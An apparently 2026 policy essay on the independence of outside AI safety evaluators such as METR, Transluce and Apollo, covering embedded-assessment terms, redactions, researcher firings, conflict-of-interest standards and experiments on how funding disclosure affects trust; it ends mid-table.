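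More broadly, critics complain that OpenAI has replaced Altman's promise with something smaller. As thezvi points out, none of the four tasks covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in its announcement. It linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step.

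OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

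This defence has some merit. Krell objected to Anthropic's programme on the grounds that six people can't cover a whole company, and a team that spends four months on four defined claims may well reach firmer conclusions than one that tries to examine everything. But OpenAI could narrow the questions and still let assessors read Slack or meet any employee who wants to talk. It has not explained why it needs to limit this access. The limits may protect trade secrets, but the assessors already have access to unreleased models and training data, which are probably more valuable to a competitor than most staff conversations.

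### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI employees also had a recent reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. On October 1 the company said it had fired three people for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the alleged mishandling concerned work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety or alignment.

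Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

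Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers said in their joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

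OpenAI's research leaders answered the letter on October 9. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement. OpenAI declined to give more detail because it generally keeps employment matters private.

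The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Someone can be an outspoken critic and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. The best evidence would be the messages the three sent to outsiders, the written rules at the time, and records of how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other employees. An outside lawyer could review all of this without publishing it.

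Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has not done so outright, and it signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later. But Korbak saw the terms as confirmation that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" from employee-like access. He knows the subject unusually well because he was METR's contact, though he also has a grievance over his dismissal.

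Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, cautious employees will tell assessors less than the rules allow, because they know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an evaluator but don't know what those colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing examples of what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish good-faith answers.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

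METR's access at Anthropic produced a report on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from using AI to do AI research. Anthropic says this project is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. The report is therefore a test of METR's independence but not of the terms Anthropic announced in October.

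METR had scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had published lower figures over the previous months:

| Source and date | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Speed of research with AI help, compared with no AI help | Significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
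| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | Speed-up, not further defined in the public summary | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration, without METR's newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR, November | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November | Overall judgment for October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

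The August statement comes from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and the September figure from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's benchmark figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Both of METR's estimates apply to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower.

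September's "at least 1.5 times" is consistent with METR's 1.9, because it is a minimum and METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders could not have made that correction because they didn't have the scores.

The August statement can also be compatible with a doubling, because it measures something different. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without the extra AI help would have been 1.2. The speed-up from AI is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than double. This calculation is rough because researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period.

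METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News.

### Did METR act independently?

That criticism is the strongest sign of independence in METR's work at Anthropic, because METR contradicted a named company document while still depending on the company for access. In a May review, METR had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research but found that the report didn't adequately support it (METR, 2026).

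METR was also skeptical of the company's most dramatic numbers. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

The headline finding is a weaker test of independence, because Anthropic may not have wanted to suppress it. A doubling was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

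According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on managing risk, and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment in the coming weeks.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October terms for embedded staff. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also refused a few of METR's data requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers where a finding depended on hidden evidence.

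METR was openly unhappy that the public "has to rely on METR’s judgment much more than would be ideal", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's team disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence, so an outside expert who saw it might reasonably have reached a different estimate.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he gave two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR is worried about.

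The second reason is serious, because if a particular training method doubled Anthropic's progress, publishing it could help every competitor do the same. But both reasons support withholding the same information, so nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell which one justified a given redaction. Anthropic could label each redaction as commercial, safety-related or both, and METR could state whether it agrees.

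The full report could also be shown to selected outsiders without being published. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi adds that members should want to see the unredacted version. A quieter option would be to give the report to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules, who would publish only whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The Health Effects Institute similarly used a separate committee to judge studies its first committee had chosen.

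## Disclosure and recusal rules for AI evaluators

While METR was assessing how fast Anthropic's models were improving, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR's report included a checklist question about whether anyone on the evaluation also worked for the company, and METR accurately answered no. Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* to argue that the checklist misses many of the ties that matter. He also led the studies of company ties in social media research, so he came to AI evaluation with strong opinions about industry influence.

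The checklist is part of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The Forum is a network of twelve organizations, founded and chaired by Transluce, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, is AEF-1's first named author. METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

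The evaluators helped write the rules for their own employers. Many professions do this because few outsiders know the work well enough, and someone had to write the first rules for AI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators still had no uniform rules, even though they depend on the companies they assess. Their role in writing the rules is still a good reason to compare AEF-1 with the rules of fields that have had this problem for longer.

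### What AEF-1 requires

Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. If a competitor of the developer owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose this. The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. More generally, it must clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

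Much of the disagreement is about how far that general duty extends. A pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict, so a conscientious evaluator would disclose it without a specific question. Bak-Coleman objects that no specific question on the checklist covers it. In his study of social media articles, many authors declared no competing interests despite having company ties, which suggests that specific questions matter. People are more likely to mention a job they left two years ago if a form has a question about the past four years.

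Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy takes about one, and that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI. The objection to length is weak, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. The objection to the references is stronger, because medicine had already solved some of the problems he found.

Outsiders may struggle to check whether an evaluator meets the standard. A reader who sees "no financial control" on a checklist usually has to trust the evaluator. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to their set of evaluation projects, they had to judge independence from public signs because the companies' contracts were secret. They also found that the standard fitted some of the projects imperfectly.

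### What the Forum's letter adds

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people had signed it by then, all in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

Under the letter's rules, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any payment that depends on its findings. A flat fee for the evaluation would be acceptable. Apollo Research's *Our norms* similarly rules out pay that depends on the outcome, but Apollo generally wants a fair market rate for its work. OpenAI therefore probably pays Apollo for its current assessment, although neither has published an amount.

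A ban on contingent pay would have done little in Gujarat, where a reputation for leniency brought auditors more work. The letter's signatories seem aware of this problem, because they also want evaluators to be confident of continued funding after an unflattering report, though they don't specify who would provide it. Their conditions also include protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

The rest of the letter is mostly about access and publication. The signatories want evaluators to see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, talk to staff one-on-one and communicate directly with the board. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for things like security and customers' data. The signatories also want several evaluators at each company, free to report where they disagree.

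None of this is binding. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted terms with OpenAI that bar it from publishing results about models used only internally. He may reasonably have thought limited access was better than none. But if evaluators accept less than their own minimum, companies have little reason to offer more.

### Rules for journals and panels

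The table compares the Forum's rules with rules from other fields that Bak-Coleman cites. PNAS is a leading scientific journal. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines for doctors.

| Tie | AI Evaluator Forum | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Past jobs and consulting | AEF-1's employment question covers only current work | PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before an article's submission |
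| Competitors | AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's shares in the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor's control | The heart associations count ties to companies whose products compete with one in the guideline |
| Role of a person with a tie | The letter's signatories want evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts | The heart associations let a panelist discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them |

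AEF-1 is stricter than journals in one respect. An evaluator under the developer's control fails outright, whereas a medical journal will usually publish work by a drug company's employees if they declare their employer. The medical editors' disclosure form is meant to inform readers about authors' interests, and readers then decide how much weight to give the article.

Panels need tougher rules than journals because their members make decisions together. A public research funder such as UK Research and Innovation normally keeps a panel member out of the discussion of an application from that member's own university. Because a guideline panel needs people who know the drugs, the heart associations let conflicted experts speak but not vote, which means those experts can still persuade the other members.

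### Three evaluators with recent ties

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties that AEF-1's employment question missed.

The METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic had the most obvious conflict. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so a job offer that included shares could have been very valuable. But METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, even though the checklist had no question on the subject. The example shows a fault in the checklist more than a lack of candour at METR. Readers still can't tell from the disclosure alone what the evaluator worked on or whether he or she should have stepped aside once the talks began.

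The second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent job at OpenAI, which PNAS's 48-month window would have covered. He is credited for "Evaluations and infrastructure", which could mean anything from writing software to judging how dangerous OpenAI's models are, and these roles call for different precautions.

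The third is Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risk that its models could manipulate people. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, and he later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Hewitt discloses the consulting on his own website, but Bak-Coleman doesn't say whether Transluce's report also disclosed it. Besides the financial tie, a consultant who helped assess a model before release may be reluctant to find that the assessment missed something.

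METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), sets a broader test. METR's staff write down every potential conflict on the team and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". According to its website, METR tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses in its reports any that it can't.

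This is a better test than AEF-1's employment question, because it covers past jobs, pending offers and anything else an outsider might care about. It also takes account of what each person did. Its weakness is that METR decides what a reasonable outsider would think. People who know and like a colleague will probably find his old job less worrying than a stranger would. METR could ask a few people with no connection to it to read the full list and answer the question, and publish their answers.

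### Competitors and relatives

An unusual problem arises when an AI company's competitor owns a stake in the firm that helps monitor its training. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire to help monitor and debug its training runs. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

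The stake could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, since Anthropic might gain from a damaging report. However, Goodfire also has reason to please OpenAI, which is its client and reportedly wanted to buy it. These interests may not cancel out, because one could affect what Goodfire publishes and the other what it tells OpenAI in private. Under the heart associations' approach, anyone with a tie to Anthropic could contribute to the technical work but would have no say in the conclusions. That is harder to arrange when the whole company has the tie.

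Family ties are easier to hide. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example in which a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organization that evaluates the company. AEF-1 appears to cover shares owned directly by a spouse or dependant, but he thinks it is too lax about other relatives, friends and colleagues.

The rule needs a limit, because evaluators can't be expected to know every cousin's investments. A workable rule could cover shares that the evaluator knows a sibling, parent or housemate owns, and any shares the evaluator gave away in the past few years. Including shares given away would make the rule apply to the founder in the example without requiring anyone to question their relatives.

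### Future access and donors' shares

Bak-Coleman's founder also worries that he won't be invited back after an unfavourable report. A disclosure form can't do much about this. Every evaluator that wants to see unreleased models has the same worry, so readers would learn nothing from seeing it disclosed in each report.

Contracts can help more than disclosure forms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the parties settle independence, conflicts of interest and legal protection before a review starts. A developer could commit to two or three assessments at once, so that an unfavourable report on the first would not put the second at risk, though the evaluator would still want more work from the developer afterwards. A rule that gives accredited evaluators access regardless of the developer's wishes would remove this problem, but only a government could enforce one.

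Bak-Coleman's last criticism concerns donors. He says that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. He asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and oil money funded the charities and the inspectors.

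His examples of shared staff are accurate but show different things. Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani is on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Hedley's career includes a company that evaluators assess, so it bears on independence from industry. Dattani's two roles matter more if METR and Transluce ever have to check each other's work. (Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw his map of these connections, and he has asked readers to report mistakes.)

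Under existing rules, readers can learn a donor's name without learning whether the donor owns shares in a company under assessment, or how many. METR, for example, refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies, but its publicly named donors include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive in the New America dispute, and his wife Wendy. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind on risk assessments. There is no public evidence that Schmidt has tried to influence METR.

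A funder's financial conflict of interest could be large. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $2 million a year and owns $500 million of shares in the company the evaluator assesses. If a bad report lowers the share price by 1%, the foundation loses $5 million, more than twice its annual grant. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity still has more to give away when the share price rises.

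Still, the link from a donor's shares to an evaluator's findings is weaker than the link from a client's fee. An evaluator who doesn't know about the shares can't write a report to protect them. Even so, the donor could decline to renew the grant or could have chosen a friendly evaluator. Many of these donors also give because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe, so they may want alarming findings even if those cost them money. That could bias an evaluator too, and the comparison with oil companies doesn't account for it.

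Publishing donors' holdings would help readers, but evaluators would also learn whose shares to worry about. Donors could instead report their holdings to someone outside the evaluator, who would publish the total for each AI company without naming the donors. Small evaluators with one dominant donor would need a different solution, because everyone would know whose shares they were.

Apollo has a rule against accepting grants or investments, outside its contracts, from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Yet it took a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributes. Apollo may think the rule doesn't cover pooled funds, and it would help if Apollo explained this next to the rule.

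Bak-Coleman reports that people involved in the Forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second. Their response did not answer his questions about donors, but it shifted the argument from personal connections to the rules' requirements, which the Forum can change.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Bak-Coleman mostly proposes more disclosure, which a 2005 experiment suggests can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess how much money was in jars of coins. Advisers, who could see the jars better, sent them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. They told some guessers that their advisers were paid for high guesses, and those advisers knew the guessers had been told.

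Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested higher amounts, and they went higher still when the guessers knew about the incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. An invented example shows how disclosure can make a guesser more sceptical but less accurate. A jar contains $15. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $18 and the guesser takes off $1, ending up $2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $22 and the guesser takes off $3, ending up $4 too high.

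The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The same team found similar effects in further experiments in 2011. But in 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it.

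What these results imply for evaluators depends on the kind of tie. A disclosure rule might persuade an evaluator to turn down a job interview or sell some shares. But she can't undo three years at OpenAI or make her employer less dependent on access, so disclosing those ties could have the worse effect. Advisers in laboratory experiments also have no reputation to protect and publish no methods, whereas an evaluator who exaggerates in a detailed report risks embarrassment when someone repeats the test. Redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic weaken this check, because they leave readers with little information for deciding how much to discount a finding.

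### Recusal when most experts have ties

Recusal avoids the problem of discounting because the person with the tie no longer shapes the conclusion. Apollo already recuses people from an evaluation if it considers them to have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. How burdensome recusal is depends on what counts as a tie.

Suppose an evaluator needs a team of six and there are 20 qualified people. In the Abdallas' count, 84% of the computer scientists with known records had a company tie at some point in their careers. At that rate, a rule against any past tie would leave about three people. In the social media study, which counted only recent ties, 21% of authors had one. At that rate, a rule against recent ties would leave about 16. Neither group consists of AI evaluators, whose ties may be more common, but the number of years a rule covers clearly makes a large difference.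 A rule against any past tie would also exclude former employees who know where a company's tests are weak.

The heart associations' compromise is hard to apply to AI evaluation, because evaluators rarely vote. They affect results through many small decisions, such as which prompts to try, when to stop looking and which transcripts to show colleagues. Barring a former OpenAI employee from the final discussion would come too late if she had already designed the tests. It would make more sense to let her explain OpenAI's systems and suggest weaknesses, while colleagues without ties choose the tests, interpret the results and write the conclusions. METR already records how staff with conflicts of interest contributed, so it could publish this division of work with little extra work.

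Job negotiations need a stricter rule because staff can choose when to have them. Evaluation organizations could require anyone who begins negotiating with a company under assessment to tell a manager the same day and leave the assessment. A waiting period of six months or a year before taking the job would also make it harder for a company to reward a favorable report. But AI companies can pay far more than non-profits, and some good researchers might refuse to work for an evaluation organization if they then couldn't take those jobs for a year. The organizations could pay people during the waiting period, which would be expensive, though METR at least has enough donations to try it.

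## How company funding affects public trust in findings

Evaluators adopt disclosure and recusal rules partly so that readers will trust their reports. Researchers can measure how much a funder's name affects that trust by showing people copies of the same study that differ only in the funder named.

### Doctors and invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how funding disclosures affect doctors' views of drug trials. The researchers sent summaries of three trials of made-up drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. They randomly varied the funder named in each summary (a drug company, the NIH or none) and the trial's rigour (high, medium or low). Trials of different rigour differed in features such as blinding, sample size, dropout rates and length of follow-up.

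The doctors could tell good methods from bad and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But even when the methods were the same, they were half as willing to prescribe after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012). They discounted company-funded trials, good or bad, by a similar amount, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

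Kesselheim and colleagues were worried that doctors discounted company-funded trials, because they thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, agreed. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the journal's own blog, took the doctors' side. The funding effect in drug trials gives the doctors some support, since standard checks of a trial's methods don't explain it. It is harder to judge whether the doctors discounted the trials by the right amount, since nobody knows how willing they should have been to prescribe an imaginary drug.

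The doctors also knew that the study was about funding, which may have made them pay more attention to the funder than they usually would. Two other randomized trials found less evidence that funding disclosures affect trust. Among Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports average credibility ratings of 4.64 for abstracts that disclosed industry funding and 4.76 for those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The psychiatrists rated abstracts with negative outcomes as more credible (5.10) than those with positive outcomes (4.29). Perhaps they distrusted favorable findings about drugs regardless of who funded the research. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on family doctors' confidence.

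### Payment matters less than control

*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) compared many kinds of conflict of interest in one survey of academic economists and 1,500 US adults. Participants read a finding and rated how much they believed it, then learned of a possible conflict and rated how much this changed their trust.

| What participants learned | Average change in trust |
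|---|---|
| An interested company gave the researcher a grant | −34% |
| An interested company paid the researcher a consulting fee | −40% |
| The data were private | −20% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had given up that right | +12% |

To calculate the percentages, the researchers converted words to numbers, for example by counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. Other conversions change the size of the figures but not the pattern. A bigger problem is that the survey told everyone it was about conflicts of interest and then asked them directly how much each one mattered, which may have encouraged strong answers. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied.

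The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits better with a fear that researchers deceive themselves than with a fear that they sell their results. But the explanation may be more mundane, since each participant saw only one amount and may not have known whether $10,000 was a lot.

In the survey, the company's right to review the paper reduced trust the most. This suggests that METR's refusal of company money may do less for its credibility than its right to publish its work at Anthropic without approval. However, participants may have thought a right to review the paper included a right to block it. They did not judge a narrow redaction right like Anthropic's, which might reduce trust less.

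Giving up the right to review is the only safeguard of this kind in the survey, and it mostly reassured experts. Trust rose by 19% among the leading economists and 23% among the others, but by only 3% among the public, an increase that could be due to chance. An AI company that waives its right to review may therefore gain the trust of other researchers without persuading much of the public.

Experts lost less trust in a conflicted study when it was in their own field. When the author of a trading strategy study had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study industries and competition. When a highly paid expert witness had written a merger study, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among the competition specialists. This is a reason to doubt any test, such as METR's, in which insiders guess how a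 reasonable outsider would react to a colleague's ties.

### Suspicion of work that has no conflict

A fall in trust after disclosure understates how much less readers value a conflicted paper, because they already suspected that some papers were conflicted. Barrios and colleagues correct for this. In a simplified version of their model, a paper without a conflict is worth 1 and a conflicted one is worth 1 − d. If readers expect a share λ of papers to have conflicts, they start by valuing an unlabelled paper at 1 − λd. Disclosure then lowers their valuation to 1 − d. If r is the proportional fall, solving for d gives

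d = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r))

Trust fell by an average of 28% in the survey, and the researchers judged that 39% of recent papers in a leading economics journal had a potential conflict of interest. The discount that readers apply to a conflicted paper, d, is therefore 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or about 0.39. This means readers value a conflicted paper about 39% less than an identical one without a conflict.

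The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much conflicts of interest hurt researchers who have none. An unlabelled paper has a credibility of 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85, so researchers without conflicts lose about 15% of their credibility because readers can't tell them apart from those with conflicts. Disclosure should fix this, but only if people believe it is complete, and only 2% of the economists thought their profession disclosed its conflicts properly.

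### Adding public partners to a company project

Pooled funds such as the UK's Alignment Project combine money from companies, governments and charities. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested whether people find a corporate research partner more acceptable when other kinds of organization are also involved. They described a planned study of trans fats to 526 people and one of genetically modified grains to 627 others. The partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Participants rated the partnership's fairness from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it would hide unwelcome findings.

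| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the government agency | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Kellogg's and the non-profit | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Kellogg's and all three | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| All three without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Adding one partner to Kellogg's raised the fairness rating slightly at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Adding all three closed roughly half of the gap in the first study and more than three-quarters in the second, but each of these groups had only 26 to 44 people. Across all 15 combinations, including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points in the first study and 0.73 in the second, while including the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. The university and the agency had no clear effect on fairness in either study.

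In a third study, 222 people explained their views of a partnership. Of those who read about one that included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% of those who read about one that didn't. One person was reminded of the tobacco industry. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check.

The participants were paid online volunteers, so they don't represent the whole public, and they judged a plan without seeing any results. Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's because students in an earlier test liked it better than similar companies, so a less popular company might damage trust more. They left other safeguards, such as independent advisory boards, to later research. These results give governments little reason to expect that adding their name will make people trust company-funded research, although people who read AI evaluations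 may know more about the safeguards than these volunteers did.

### Who Americans want to test AI

Surveys about AI are consistent with the experiments, and companies ranked lowest in them. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 72% of US adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. (People could evidently choose more than one.) In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, people also preferred scientific organizations and government regulators over technology companies to decide how advanced AI develops.

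Newer polls have similar results. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly served the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

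Public trust in governments is also limited. When Verasight's respondents were asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% didn't know enough to say. CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately.

These polls give little guidance on who should pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in favour of independent experts as evidence of public demand for private auditors. But people who want independent experts may not mean auditors chosen and paid by the developer, which the Illinois law allows. They might still get used to that arrangement. In a survey of 300 institutional investors by an audit industry group, 91% trusted the accuracy of companies' audited accounts, even though 35% were very or extremely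 concerned about auditors' independence, according to Accounting Today's *Institutional investors trust audits, but want independence*.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied who funded an AI evaluation while keeping the evaluation the same. The closest, *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman), compared trust in firms and governments as regulators of AI services. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed experiments from 2020 to 2026 but focused on matters such as privacy, transparency and fairness.

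Kesselheim's design would adapt well to AI safety research. Participants would read a two-page safety report on an invented model. Each report would name one funder, chosen at random from the developer, a pool of AI companies, a government and a charity. Half of the reports would describe a thorough test, with many attempts and good tools, and half a hasty one. Half would describe the model as safe and half as dangerous. The researchers should not tell participants that the study is about funding until the end.

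Studies of public trust in company-funded research should ask participants for a decision as well as a rating. Participants could say whether they would allow the model's release, or bet a few dollars on whether a second team would get the same result. Those who bet against a result out of careless suspicion could lose money.

The study would need about 256 people per funder (16 ÷ 0.25²) to have an 80% probability of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two funders. It would need four times as many people, or about 4,100 across the four funders, to detect an effect of the same size on the more interesting question of whether a thorough test reduces the penalty for company funding. Recruiting that many people is affordable with the public but impossible with AI policy officials, so a smaller study of officials could detect only large effects.

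A second version could keep the funder the same and vary whether it can approve the whole report, remove only trade secrets, or make no changes. Companies and evaluators are negotiating these terms now, and nobody knows how much each one reduces public trust.

### When trust and accuracy come apart

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only perceived bias. Checking for actual bias requires separate evidence of whether the findings were correct, and that evidence exists for several of the cases.

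| | Readers have reason to suspect bias | Readers have little reason to suspect bias |
|---|---|---|
| Biased work | Gujarat's factory audits before the reform | The ventilation study funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research |
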